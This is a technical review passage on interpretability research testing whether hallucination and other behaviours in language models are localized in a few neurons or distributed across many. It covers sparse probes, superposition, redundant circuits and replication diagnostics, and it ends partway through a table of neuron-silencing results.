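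On a much larger sample of text, however, the same neurons responded to many unrelated word sequences, some more strongly than to the original phrase. Gurnee and colleagues then added up the activations of three neurons that all responded to "social security". The sum separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else they observed, because few other phrases activated all three neurons. They believe this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

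Compound words are unusually well suited to superposition. Only one two-word sequence can end at a given token, so two of them are never present at once, which rules out the harmful kind of interference between features that are active together. But a made-up answer can occur with almost any topic, language or style. The compound-word result is therefore better evidence that superposition exists in language models than that superposition explains hallucination.

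To check that the neuron axes were meaningful, Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons in each of several early layers with the 50 best random mixtures of neurons. The neurons predicted the phrases better. Usually one to five neurons stood out, but all 50 scored well. As they added neurons to a probe, its error fell steadily, then leveled off at a certain number of neurons. They suggest that this number may indicate how many neurons encode the phrase, though the error could also level off because the remaining neurons repeat information already in the probe.

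"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" gives indirect evidence that superposition is most common in early layers. In toy models, neurons that have to filter out interference tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases. In the Pythia models, this pattern was much more pronounced in roughly the first quarter of the layers.

### Context neurons in middle layers

By contrast, for features that describe a whole passage, Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons in middle layers that were active almost only in French text, in Go code, or in US patent documents. These neurons seem to help with ambiguous tokens. For instance, many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model was active on it only in Go.

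They then set individual context neurons to zero and measured the model's prediction error. The error rose in the neuron's own context and hardly changed in others, which is good evidence that the neuron influences the model specifically in that context. But zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the smallest model and by only 0.2% in the largest.

The effect was thus 40 times smaller in a model with 43 times as many neurons. That is roughly what we would expect if models of every size used the same share of their neurons to process French, although two models aren't enough to establish a trend. Larger models might also be better at compensating for a missing neuron. In either case, a neuron can predict French almost perfectly even though the model barely needs it to process French.

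Gurnee and colleagues also warn that it is extremely hard to prove a neuron has only one function. For example, the French neuron was active on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons did not activate inside comments. A sufficiently rare second function would not show up in a random sample of text.

### Larger models

On average, predicting a feature took fewer neurons in larger models, but this depended on the feature. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to predict from a few neurons as models grew, while parts of speech and compound words showed little change. For some simple properties of the text, such as capitalization, the smallest models seemed to have the sparsest representations.

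Gurnee and colleagues suggest that model size has two opposing effects on how many neurons represent a feature. A large model has room to give a neuron to a feature that a small one represents poorly or not at all. It can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and words capitalized for emphasis online. A probe for capital letters would then need several neurons, so the feature would look more distributed even though each neuron had become more specialized. "Hallucination" may also be a broad category that large models split in this way.

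### Where sparse probes failed

In their experiment closest to hallucination, Gurnee and colleagues probed models on true and false completions of factual statements, hoping to find a neuron for falsehood. They failed, and probes with few neurons did poorly. Accuracy kept rising with the number of neurons, reaching 90% in the best layer at about 1,024. Only 1,024 neurons had passed their initial filter, so accuracy might have continued to rise with more.

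Gao and colleagues needed only a few dozen neurons, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies may well have measured different things. Gao and colleagues used newer and often much larger models, chose neurons from all layers at once, and tested answers that the models had produced themselves. In the earlier study, Gurnee and colleagues supplied the false statements, and they suspect that their dense probe detected surprise at an unexpected completion instead of falsehood. How sparse a behavior looks can therefore depend on how researchers turn it into a dataset.

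Gurnee and colleagues also found single neurons that predicted a person's gender, their occupation or whether they were alive. Removing these neurons one at a time had very little effect on the model's answers to questions about the same facts. They suggest that the model may have computed the fact earlier, so that the neurons merely respond to it, or that other neurons may be able to take over. They also warn that a search for the sparsest probe can miss such redundant neurons.

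Needing several neurons doesn't prove superposition either. A probe for athletes might combine one neuron for baseball players with another for basketball players, each representing a single feature. One can check whether the neurons are active for the same people. That check doesn't work for a feature such as "living female soccer player", because separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer would all be active together, as neurons in superposition would.

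### Probing learned features instead of neurons

If superposition were the main reason that a concept looks spread over many neurons, separating the overlapping features should make the concept look sparse. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate them, and Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether they improve probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and trained probes on either Gemma 2 9B's activations or the features that an autoencoder had learned from those activations. The autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between the yes and no examples.

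With plenty of training data, probes on learned features beat ordinary probes on only 2.2% of the tasks. They did not help on average when training data was scarce, when one answer was much more common than the other, or when some labels were wrong. Probes with 128 features did better than probes with 16. Many concepts therefore still looked somewhat spread out after the autoencoder had supposedly separated the features.

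This could mean that the concepts combine many features, or that current autoencoders find the wrong ones. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a perfect list of features might give a probe only a small advantage, so the experiment is at most weak evidence against superposition.

Their case studies tell us more about what a sparse predictor has found. One feature identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. Another feature distinguished AI-written text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, AI-written passages more often ended with a period and human ones with a space. Both predictors were extremely sparse, but the first tracked something narrower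 than the intended concept, and the second tracked an incidental difference in punctuation.

### A signal that every neuron shares

A behavior can also be distributed without superposition. Suppose every neuron in a model carries the same weak signal about hallucination. Each neuron's activation, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 within each group of answers, averages 0.6 higher for hallucinations than for correct answers. The rest of the variation is noise, which has a correlation of 0.1 between any two neurons.

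Since all the neurons are alike, the best probe on k of them simply adds up their activations. The gap between the two group averages is then 0.6k, and the variance within each group is k + 0.1k(k − 1). Dividing the square of the gap by the variance gives the squared separation:

D² = k · 0.6² / (1 + (k − 1) · 0.1)

If the noise is normally distributed and both kinds of answer are equally common, the best cutoff lies halfway between the averages. The probe's accuracy is then Φ(D/2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

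| Neurons in the probe | Separation D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 62% |
| 10 | 1.38 | 75% |
| 35 | 1.69 | 80% |
| All 348,160 | 1.90 | 83% |

Thirty-five neurons, or one in 10,000, come within three percentage points of the whole model, although nothing is localized. The gap is similar to the 1 to 3% that Gao and colleagues gained with an L2 penalty, which may be a coincidence.

The correlated noise makes this possible. We can think of each neuron as carrying a faint copy of one internal signal, which is itself right 83% of the time, plus its own noise. Adding neurons averages out their individual noise but can't correct errors in the shared signal. As k grows, D² approaches 0.6²/0.1, or 3.6, the same value ten neurons with fully independent noise would give. Accuracy therefore levels off early even though every neuron carries the signal.

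If the behavior is distributed, the few selected neurons would matter little to the model. If a later layer averaged all 348,160 neurons, silencing 35 of them would remove about one ten-thousandth of the signal. Not every behavior can work this way, because verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B nearly disappeared when Arora and colleagues held about 200 neurons at their average values.

### Chosen neurons against random ones

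If all neurons were equally good, as this model assumes, any 35 chosen at random should do as well as the 35 that a probe selects. The H-Neurons in Mistral-7B were about 17 percentage points more accurate than random neurons, which rules out a perfectly uniform code there but leaves open an uneven one, in which many neurons carry the signal and some carry much more of it than others.

Several recent studies have found patterns that fit an uneven code. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) uses a stricter control than Gao and colleagues did, because its random sets have the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set. The researchers drew 250 such sets for each size from 4 to 256 neurons. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average in all three models at every size. Outside TriviaQA, they had no advantage at any size in a Qwen model, an advantage up to 64 neurons in Mistral, and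 a slight advantage up to 128 in Llama. The researchers conclude that the selected neurons are "efficient coordinates" for a compact predictor, but not the only neurons with information about hallucination.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026), a study of hallucination in medical answers, reports that random sets of neurons, matched in size to the selected sets, predicted hallucination with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.86. The study's L1 probe kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, far more than in any of the sets that Gao and colleagues found, so an L1 probe for hallucination doesn't always return a tiny set.

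Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, made a similar comparison for grammar. They took 50,000 ordinary sentences, damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained probes to tell the originals from the damaged copies. They used an L1 penalty to select between 0.01% and 0.5% of the coordinates and compared these with random sets of the same size, averaged over 30 draws. On a separate test of grammatical judgment, about ten selected coordinates worked well. Random sets also carried a good deal of information, and the advantage of the selected sets was greatest at the smallest sizes.

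Wang and colleagues infer that the signal is distributed but that a small subset holds a disproportionate share of it. But their coordinates come from the hidden state passed between layers, which has no privileged basis, so the success of random coordinates is weaker evidence of a distributed code than the success of random neurons would be.

A small change to the uniform model shows how an uneven code could produce such results. Suppose 1,000 of the 348,160 neurons carry the shared signal as strongly as before, with a separation of 0.6 each, and all the others have a separation of only about 0.11. A probe with 35 strong neurons is still right 80% of the time. A random set of 35 will usually contain only weak neurons and be right about 62% of the time, no better than one strong neuron alone. The gap of 18 percentage points is close to the one in Mistral-7B. It shrinks by about half with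 256 neurons in each set, because the signals from many weak neurons add up.

The 1,000 strong neurons could supply 28 separate sets of 35, all equally accurate, so the 18-point gap doesn't show that the selected neurons are special. The weak neurons are so numerous that together they would give a more precise reading of the shared signal than all the strong ones. If later layers combined every neuron optimally, the 35 that the probe selected would provide about 0.3% of the information about that signal.

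## The case that many different subsets would do as well

The 28 interchangeable sets of 35 neurons in the last example would all predict the behavior equally well. On a stronger version of the redundancy reading, a model also contains several sets of parts that could each produce the behavior. Most of the evidence for this stronger version comes from attention heads (the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer), whole feed-forward blocks, and the connections between them. This evidence is weaker than it first looks.

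### Redundant, distributed or held in reserve

Neurons can be redundant for a probe even when the model uses them together as a distributed code. In the invented example, any three of the 100 neurons were enough for the probe, but the model used all 100.

Redundant parts can also work in two ways. The alternatives may all be active in normal operation, or one may stay quiet until another fails. Ablating two sets, A and B, separately and together helps to tell the cases apart:

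| Arrangement | B in normal operation | A or B alone | A removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing alternatives | Active | Works | Still works | Fails |
| Backup | Quiet | Works | Works once B takes over | Fails |
| Distributed code | Active | Works in part | Fails in part | Fails |
| Both required | Active | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Whether two sets of neurons appear redundant can depend on the measure. If sets A and B each add 3 logits in favor of the right word, removing A halves the model's margin, as in a distributed code. But the model still ranks the right word first, so a researcher who measures only accuracy would call the two sets redundant.

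### Spare coordinates and backup heads

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) studied two language models, BERT and XLNet. They used "neuron" to mean a coordinate of a layer's output, not of z, and counted 9,984 in BERT. They grouped neurons with correlated activations, kept one at random from each group and trained classifiers on the ones they kept. They could discard 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% in XLNet without losing accuracy.

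Because the choice within each group was random, this is fairly direct evidence that many coordinates can replace one another as inputs to a classifier. But coordinates could be grouped together with correlations of only about 0.3, so many of the discarded ones were far from copies of the ones kept. The 1,500 or so that remained may simply have held enough information together.

Dalvi and colleagues also looked for the smallest set that kept 97% of the full accuracy on each task. In BERT, the sets ranged from 10 coordinates, for judging whether two questions mean the same thing, to 750, for dividing sentences into phrases. The smallest sets came from models fine-tuned on the task, which probably concentrated the information. Since nobody can try every combination, they extracted one set per task and classed all other coordinates as redundant or irrelevant. They did not test whether a second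 set of ten would also have kept 97% of the accuracy.

The classic case of backup comes from a 2022 study by Kevin Wang and colleagues of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. They studied indirect object identification, in which the model should prefer "Anna" to "Tom" after "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". As Chen, Jin and colleagues recount in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), some attention heads move the right name to the output, while others stay largely inactive until researchers ablate the main heads, and then take over their role.

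McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) similarly found in *The Hydra Effect* that when a model recalls facts, ablating one attention layer causes another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so would be an obvious cause of such redundancy. They also found that late feed-forward layers lower the score of the leading token. This could account for some of the apparent compensation, because these layers may lower the score less once an ablation has weakened the leading token.

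Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, describe a related process in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer tends to partly reverse the previous layer's output, and the two layers' outputs have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The correction is larger when the previous layer's output is larger. Suppose a layer adds 10 units in some direction and the next layer removes 2. Ablating the first layer also removes the correction, so the total falls by only 8 units. This looks like partial recovery, although no other component has replaced the ablated layer. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it doesn't explain the backup heads there. In most newer models, though, a smaller ablation effect than expected is weak evidence of a backup.

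### Two nearly separate subgraphs

Chen and colleagues argue that the alternatives go well beyond backups. They represent GPT-2 small as a graph whose edges carry the output of one head or feed-forward block to another, about 32,500 edges in all. A learned score for each edge determines whether it stays on, and the edges that are off contribute zero. The model's own weights don't change. Training the scores minimizes

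fidelity loss + λ_s · sparsity + λ_c · completeness loss + λ_o · overlap

The fidelity loss is low when the selected edges do the task alone, and the completeness loss is low when the model fails without them. After finding one subgraph with edge set R, the researchers search again with the overlap penalty, which is

(1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in R

where |E| is the total number of edges, l_e is the score of edge e and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Reusing an old edge therefore costs extra.

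On indirect object identification this gave two subgraphs:

| | Subgraph A | Subgraph B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Guessing between the two names would score 50%. The subgraphs share 96 edges out of 2,351, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, or 1.9%. On eight other tests, involving grammar and the documentation of Python functions, the overlap ranged from 5.1% to 11%, and accuracies were above 91%.

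Without the overlap penalty, two searches from different random starting points shared 18.5% of their edges on the name task, about eleven times as many as expected by chance. So the search tends to select certain edges, and the penalty forces it to select others.

### What twenty subgraphs have in common

Chen and colleagues then repeated the penalized search until they had twenty subgraphs for the name task, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Together these used 7,382 edges, but only 11 appeared in all twenty. Similarly, in another model, Pythia-160M, twenty subgraphs averaged 80% accuracy and shared 39 edges out of 11,470.

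Counting only the edges common to all twenty sets is a strict measure of agreement, because an edge with an 80% chance of selection in each search would appear in all twenty only about 1% of the time. The 11 edges that do appear in all twenty reach over 90% accuracy by themselves. This suggests a small shared core and a large number of interchangeable edges.

Within the 11, Chen and colleagues found three edges that score 86.7% alone. These edges form a chain from the input to the first feed-forward block, then to one attention head in layer 10, then to the output. When the researchers removed the three edges from the subgraphs they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. When they excluded the three edges from the search, they never found a subgraph with more than 80% accuracy.

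They nevertheless conclude that no component is indispensable, because cutting any one of the three edges in the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But cutting any two lowers it to about 31%, so each edge is dispensable only while the other two are intact.

Chen and colleagues' other reason for claiming that nothing is indispensable is that the search succeeds without the three edges when it is run on one sentence pattern at a time. The dataset mixes two patterns, one where the right answer is always the first name mentioned and one where it is always the second. Within a single pattern, a subgraph can pick the right name from its position without detecting which name occurs twice. That task is easier, so these subgraphs are not alternatives for the original task. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues allow that the edges shared by all the subgraphs may be essentially indispensable,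 and their results fit that view better than the claim that nothing is indispensable.

### Whether the model uses both subgraphs

Removing subgraph A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46%. If B were a standing alternative or a working backup, the model should still succeed. No row in the table above matches a case where each subgraph works alone but the model fails without A.

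A simple explanation is that removing A also removes the 96 shared edges that B needs. These probably include the three-edge chain, and cutting that chain alone lowers the full model's accuracy to 31%. The completeness loss makes this problem worse because it rewards the search for including edges whose removal breaks the model, whether or not those edges do the task. A better test would remove only the 1,062 edges that are in A but not in B. If the model still succeeded, those edges would be replaceable.

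B may also work only when the rest of the model is turned off. Chen and colleagues write that the alternative subgraphs are already active in normal operation, but they tested these subgraphs with about 96% of the model's edges set to zero. In the full model, other edges may outweigh B's output or cancel it.

A learned mask might even assemble a solution that the model never uses. There are about 2^7,200 ways to choose 1,158 edges from 32,500, and the task only requires a preference between two names. The three-edge chain may be such a solution. An attention head's query and key inputs determine which positions it reads, and its value input determines what it takes from them. The chain supplies only the value input, so the head averages over the whole sentence. Kevin Wang and colleagues found that this head normally lowers the scores of names it reads, which works against the right answer.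 With averaging, it would lower the repeated name's score twice and the right name's score once. The chain could therefore favor the right name because it appears less often, even though in the intact model other heads promote it.

Chen and colleagues tried Edge Pruning, another method that learns a mask, with two training goals. When the subgraphs only had to prefer the right name, the least similar pair overlapped by 6%. When they had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. Much of the variety thus seems to come from using too weak a training goal, though a 34% overlap is still far from agreement.

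They also tested ACDC, a method that removes edges one at a time and learns no mask. Changing the order in which it examined the heads within a layer changed the circuit. The circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 were common to all runs, so circuits can vary even without a learned mask. None of these comparisons uses an untrained network, which would show how easily the search can create a solution from parts that never learned the task.

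### The theorem

Chen and colleagues argue that such alternatives follow from superposition in high-dimensional representations. In their proof, they assume that each edge adds a fixed vector to the model's output scores, so a subgraph's effect is the sum of its edges' vectors. There are a great many subsets of edges. If we divide the space of possible sums into small boxes and there are more subsets than boxes, at least two subsets must land in the same box and have nearly the same effect. If there are enough subsets per box, some pair in the same box will also share few edges.

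The theorem needs strong assumptions. Effects must add up linearly, which is hard to believe when 96% of the edges are off, and the model must have no normalization layers. The model's top answer must outscore the others by at least γ, and removing edges must never shift any score by as much as γ/2. This last condition already guarantees that the pruned model gives the same answers. Without it, the box argument shows only that two subgraphs behave like each other, and both could be wrong. The theorem also directly assumes that two sets with little overlap and matching effects exist.

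The box argument is meant to justify that last assumption, but it fails when there are too many test prompts. The proof counts one edge per head and one per feed-forward block, or 12 × 13 = 156 in GPT-2 small, which gives at most 2^156 subsets. Each test prompt at least doubles the number of boxes, so with more than 156 prompts there are more boxes than subsets and the argument guarantees nothing. Counting the 32,500 edges used in the experiments gives far more subsets, but the proof's condition for an overlap of 4.1% would then fail beyond a few dozen prompts. Low-overlap pairs may still exist, as the experiments suggest, but the theorem doesn't explain them.

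### Different circuits for one computation

Even when two subgraphs really differ, they may carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model should continue a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, to see whether the model handles rare tokens differently.

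The circuits looked different from band to band, but those extracted for one band worked on the others. A core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Activations from one band could also replace those from another without disrupting the task. Circuits from repeated runs on the same band differed too. Makou and colleagues conclude that when several edges could work, the method has to keep only some of them, and small differences in the data can change which ones it keeps.

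They checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used separate groups of components for the two rules, and the tests found differences in both structure and function in those six. This makes the main result more convincing. That result supports the redundancy reading for the choice of edges, but suggests that researchers should be slow to call each new subgraph a new mechanism.

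In very small networks, researchers can check every candidate, which removes any doubt about the search method. Makou and colleagues report that Méloux and colleagues did this in 2025 and found several structurally different circuits, and several interpretations of what the parts computed, that met the field's usual criteria. This proves that the criteria don't guarantee a unique answer. It doesn't show how many explanations a large language model allows for a given behavior, and no one can find that out by listing them all.

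### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) ran a test closer to the sparse-probe case. They studied Mamba, a family of language models that keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention. A gate controls how strongly each token changes the summary, and it often opens wide at boundaries such as line breaks and the start-of-text marker. In Mamba-2, the channels within a head share one gate.

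In the 2.7-billion-parameter version, a probe of the gates picked out 254 heads, about 5% of the total, that respond to the start marker and to no other boundary. Call them set A. Set B contains an equal number of heads chosen for their high activation. The two share 13 heads, about as many as two random sets would. Jiang and Zhang silenced each set and measured how much the model's prediction error rose, in nats (a logarithmic unit), beyond the rise from silencing random heads:

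| Model size and tokens tested | A | B | A without the shared heads | B without the shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Both full sets matter in every row, so the probe did not find the only important heads. The results are more mixed when the heads common to both sets are left out. At the start of a text in the larger model, B's advantage over random heads disappears without the 13 shared heads. The last row is the only one where both sets still have an effect without the heads they share.

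These results also don't show that B could replace A. If it could, silencing A alone would do little harm. Two sets that each do harm when silenced look more like parts of a distributed code, or like two parts that are both required. Silencing set A together with a group of heads that respond to two kinds of boundary does give some evidence of substitution. At line breaks in the larger model, the joint effect was 9.36 nats, compared with 6.63 for the sum of the separate effects. We would expect such an excess if each group partly compensates for the loss of the other. At the start of a text, however, the joint effect was smaller than the sum.

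The signal that the probe read also had little effect in Mamba-2. Altering the gate input in the selected heads changed the error by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing their output changed it by 1.5 to 7.3. The probe did much better in the older Mamba-1, where each channel has its own gate. Silencing the selected channels raised the error at the start of a text by 2.13 nats more than silencing random ones in the largest model, and altering their gates had nearly as large an effect as silencing them. Jiang and Zhang suggest that sharing a gate forces each head to serve several purposes, though other differences between the models could also be responsible.

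Even in Mamba-1, the channels the probe selected, 29% of the total in the largest model, were not uniquely important. Silencing them cut the model's success at retrieving a fact planted in a long text from 30 trials out of 30 to none, but so did silencing an equal number of other highly active channels. In Mamba-2, the corresponding control left retrieval almost intact, which suggests that the probe's selection mattered more there.

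### From edges and heads to neurons

These findings only partly apply to neurons. An edge in GPT-2's graph carries the whole output of a head or of a feed-forward block with 3,072 neurons. The two subgraphs for the name task share 64% of their heads and blocks but only 4.1% of their edges, so they could depend on many of the same neurons and differ only in where those neurons' outputs go. Scaling a neuron, as Gao and colleagues did with H-Neurons, changes its output along every edge at once, so that kind of experiment couldn't distinguish subgraphs that use the same neurons but different edges.

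Circuits for different examples of the same task can also share most of their heads but few of their neurons. Li and Subramani extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, then measured what share of each circuit consisted of parts found in at least half of the circuits. For heads and feed-forward blocks, the median share was 89% with one scoring method and 78% with another. For neurons, it was about 4% with either method. Neurons might recur so rarely because many can substitute for one another, because each example needs different neurons, or because the scores are noisy. Noise is a serious possibility, since the neuron circuits that the two methods found for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.16.

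The 200 or so neurons for verb agreement had no complete substitute in the feed-forward layers, so redundancy has limits. For other behaviors, there is some evidence of alternative neurons, including disjoint sets that can each flip a model's answer and correlated substitutes for H-Neurons.

Researchers could test whether hallucination has such substitutes by silencing the H-Neurons alone, a second predictive set alone, and then both together. If silencing either set alone had little effect but silencing both sharply reduced made-up answers, the model would have at least two sets that could each sustain the behavior. If the joint effect were only the sum of two small ones, it would be more likely that the behavior is distributed across many neurons.

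## Are the same neurons chosen again?

Researchers need a second predictive set to find out whether hallucination has substitute neurons. The simplest way to look for one is to repeat the selection on different data. Gao and colleagues selected each model's H-Neurons only once, from trivia questions. Two studies from 2026 repeated the procedure many times. Vaddi and Vaddi reported in April that probes trained on one kind of task mostly failed on others. Cavus and colleagues reported in September that probes always transferred to some extent and that some of the same neurons were selected again.

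### The replication on Gemma

Cavus and colleagues used Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a version of it adapted for medicine. As in the original study, each model answered every question ten times, and they kept only the questions it got right all ten times or wrong all ten times. But they made three changes that affect the results. They fixed the strength of the L1 penalty instead of tuning it. They counted every neuron with a nonzero weight, including any whose activity predicts a correct answer. They also scored refusals as wrong, so a question that the model declined ten times was counted as a hallucination.

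| Model | Question set | Neurons selected | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 0.916 |
| Gemma 3 4B | NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 0.629 |
| MedGemma 4B | TriviaQA | 4 | 0.735 | 0.658 |
| MedGemma 4B | BioASQ | 7 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| MedGemma 4B | NQ-Open | 2 | 0.612 | 0.532 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracies on right and wrong answers, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes beat guessing in all six cases, but only slightly on NQ-Open.

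Cavus and colleagues say that their results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but their figure is AUROC minus 0.5, while the original figure is the accuracy of the H-Neurons minus that of random neurons. Balanced accuracy allows a fairer comparison, because half the answers in the original tests were hallucinations. The original probe for Gemma 3 4B correctly classified 76.9% of TriviaQA answers, 71.0% of BioASQ answers and 70.7% of NQ-Open answers. The replication had higher balanced accuracy on BioASQ and lower on the other two.

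*Current results*, a project page about a separate replication on Gemma 3 4B, describes a probe with 38 positively weighted neurons that correctly classified 76.5% of answers to questions it wasn't trained on. The original set was about the same size and predicted about as well, so the method produces similar detectors when different people use it. The individual neurons look less dependable, because the one with the largest weight, 1.65 times the next largest, appeared at only three of the nine penalty strengths tried.

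### Correlates, resampling and the L2 list

Cavus and colleagues propose five diagnostics for any claim that a sparse probe has localized a behavior. Three of them need only one question set. They ask whether each selected neuron has a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with some neuron outside the set, whether the same neurons return when the probe is trained on resampled data, and whether the selected neurons also have the largest weights in an L2 probe. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B:

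| Question set | Neurons with a correlate above 0.7 | Jaccard overlap between resamples | Neurons also at the top of the L2 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| BioASQ | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 2 of 8 |
| NQ-Open | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0 of 4 |

The TriviaQA row comes from a repeat run, which kept ten neurons instead of nine. Cavus and colleagues see a problem for localization if more than about 30% of the neurons have such a correlate, if the overlap is below 0.7, or if fewer than half the neurons appear in the L2 list. All three question sets fail all three tests, though BioASQ misses the overlap threshold by only 0.01. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that these thresholds are rules of thumb.

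Of the 22 neurons, 19 (86%) have a close correlate, but Cavus and colleagues don't report how many randomly chosen neurons have one too, which makes the result hard to interpret. Even with about 348,000 other neurons to compare against, sampling noise alone would not produce a correlation of 0.7 across many hundreds of answers. But neurons can vary together for ordinary reasons. CETT scores in the same layer share a denominator, and many neurons may respond to the length of an answer. If 85% of random neurons also had a correlate above 0.7, H-Neurons would not be unusual in this respect. This baseline isn't difficult to compute, since Dalvi and colleagues correlated every coordinate in their models with every other one in 2020.

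A neuron that correlates with a selected neuron may not be able to replace it, either. If the selected neuron has a correlation of 0.4 with the label and a second neuron has a correlation of 0.7 with the first, the second neuron's correlation with the label could be anything from −0.37 to 0.93. Even if the two neurons had a correlation of 0.97, the highest that Cavus and colleagues found, the second neuron's correlation with the label could be as low as 0.17. To learn whether the correlates predict hallucination equally well, one has to train a probe on them.

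Neurons that respond alike on one dataset may respond differently on another. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) found many neurons that seemed to duplicate each other's activity but very few with nearly identical weights. One possible explanation in the paper is that such neurons respond alike to common features but differently to rare ones.

Cavus and colleagues tested resampling with five bootstrap samples, each made by drawing training examples at random, with repeats allowed, until the sample was as large as the original. An overlap of 0.47 between two sets of ten means they share about six neurons. On BioASQ, six or seven of the eight neurons are chosen again, and on NQ-Open, two or three of the four. Two random sets of ten would share 0.0003 neurons on average, so the selection is far from arbitrary.

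The return rate of six neurons in ten also limits how many equally good alternatives each neuron can have. If the probe chose at random between two equally good candidates for each place, about five in ten would return. We would expect six in ten if the probe chose one of the two about three-quarters of the time. These results therefore don't fit a strong version of the redundancy reading, in which the probe is equally likely to pick any of hundreds of neurons.

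However, bootstrap samples all come from the same questions. A neuron that scores higher than another only by luck in the original data will tend to do so in the resamples too, so new questions might produce more switching. Bootstrapping also adds some switching, because each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and selection is less stable with less data. *RACE* (2026) measured the effect of using less data for a different way of ranking neurons in a small Qwen model. The top 1% of feed-forward neurons chosen from ten coding problems had an overlap of 0.58 with those chosen from all 378 problems. With 100 problems the overlap was 0.82, though part of the increase is automatic because the full set contains the smaller ones.

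Only 3 of the 22 neurons appear in the L2 list. We would expect low agreement if L1 had kept one neuron from each of several correlated groups, but the comparison is also very strict. A TriviaQA neuron counts only if its L2 weight is among the ten largest of 348,160, so even a neuron ranked fiftieth counts as a disagreement. The L2 ranks of the other 19 would show how many fell just outside the top ten.

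### Overlap between question sets

The fifth diagnostic compares the neurons selected for different question sets and models. In Gemma 3 4B, the selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ share four neurons, an overlap of 0.29. TriviaQA and NQ-Open share one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open share none, so no neuron is selected for all three question sets. Three of Gemma's TriviaQA neurons are also among MedGemma's BioASQ neurons. Neurons can be compared across these two models only because the models are closely related; the numbering of neurons is arbitrary in models trained independently. The best candidate for a shared neuron is number 4146 in layer 16, which is selected for TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma and for BioASQ in MedGemma.

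Random selection would produce four shared neurons with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. But some neurons may be useful to almost any probe, for instance because their scores vary a lot, so the overlap could easily exceed chance. A better baseline would be the neurons that the same procedure selects for an unrelated property, such as question length.

Retraining on TriviaQA itself selects only about six in ten of the same neurons, so we should not expect training on another question set to select more. By this standard, the overlap of four neurons between TriviaQA and BioASQ is fairly high. The lack of overlap between BioASQ and NQ-Open is weaker evidence than it seems, because the NQ-Open probe had only four neurons and its AUROC changed from 0.63 to 0.70 between two runs.

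### Silencing the selected neurons

For the remaining diagnostic, Cavus and colleagues multiplied the selected neurons' activations by 0 or 2 and measured the share of questions the model answered correctly. They used 500 questions and five random seeds. As a control, they chose the same number of random neurons in each layer.

| Model and question set | No change | Selected neurons silenced | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
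|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

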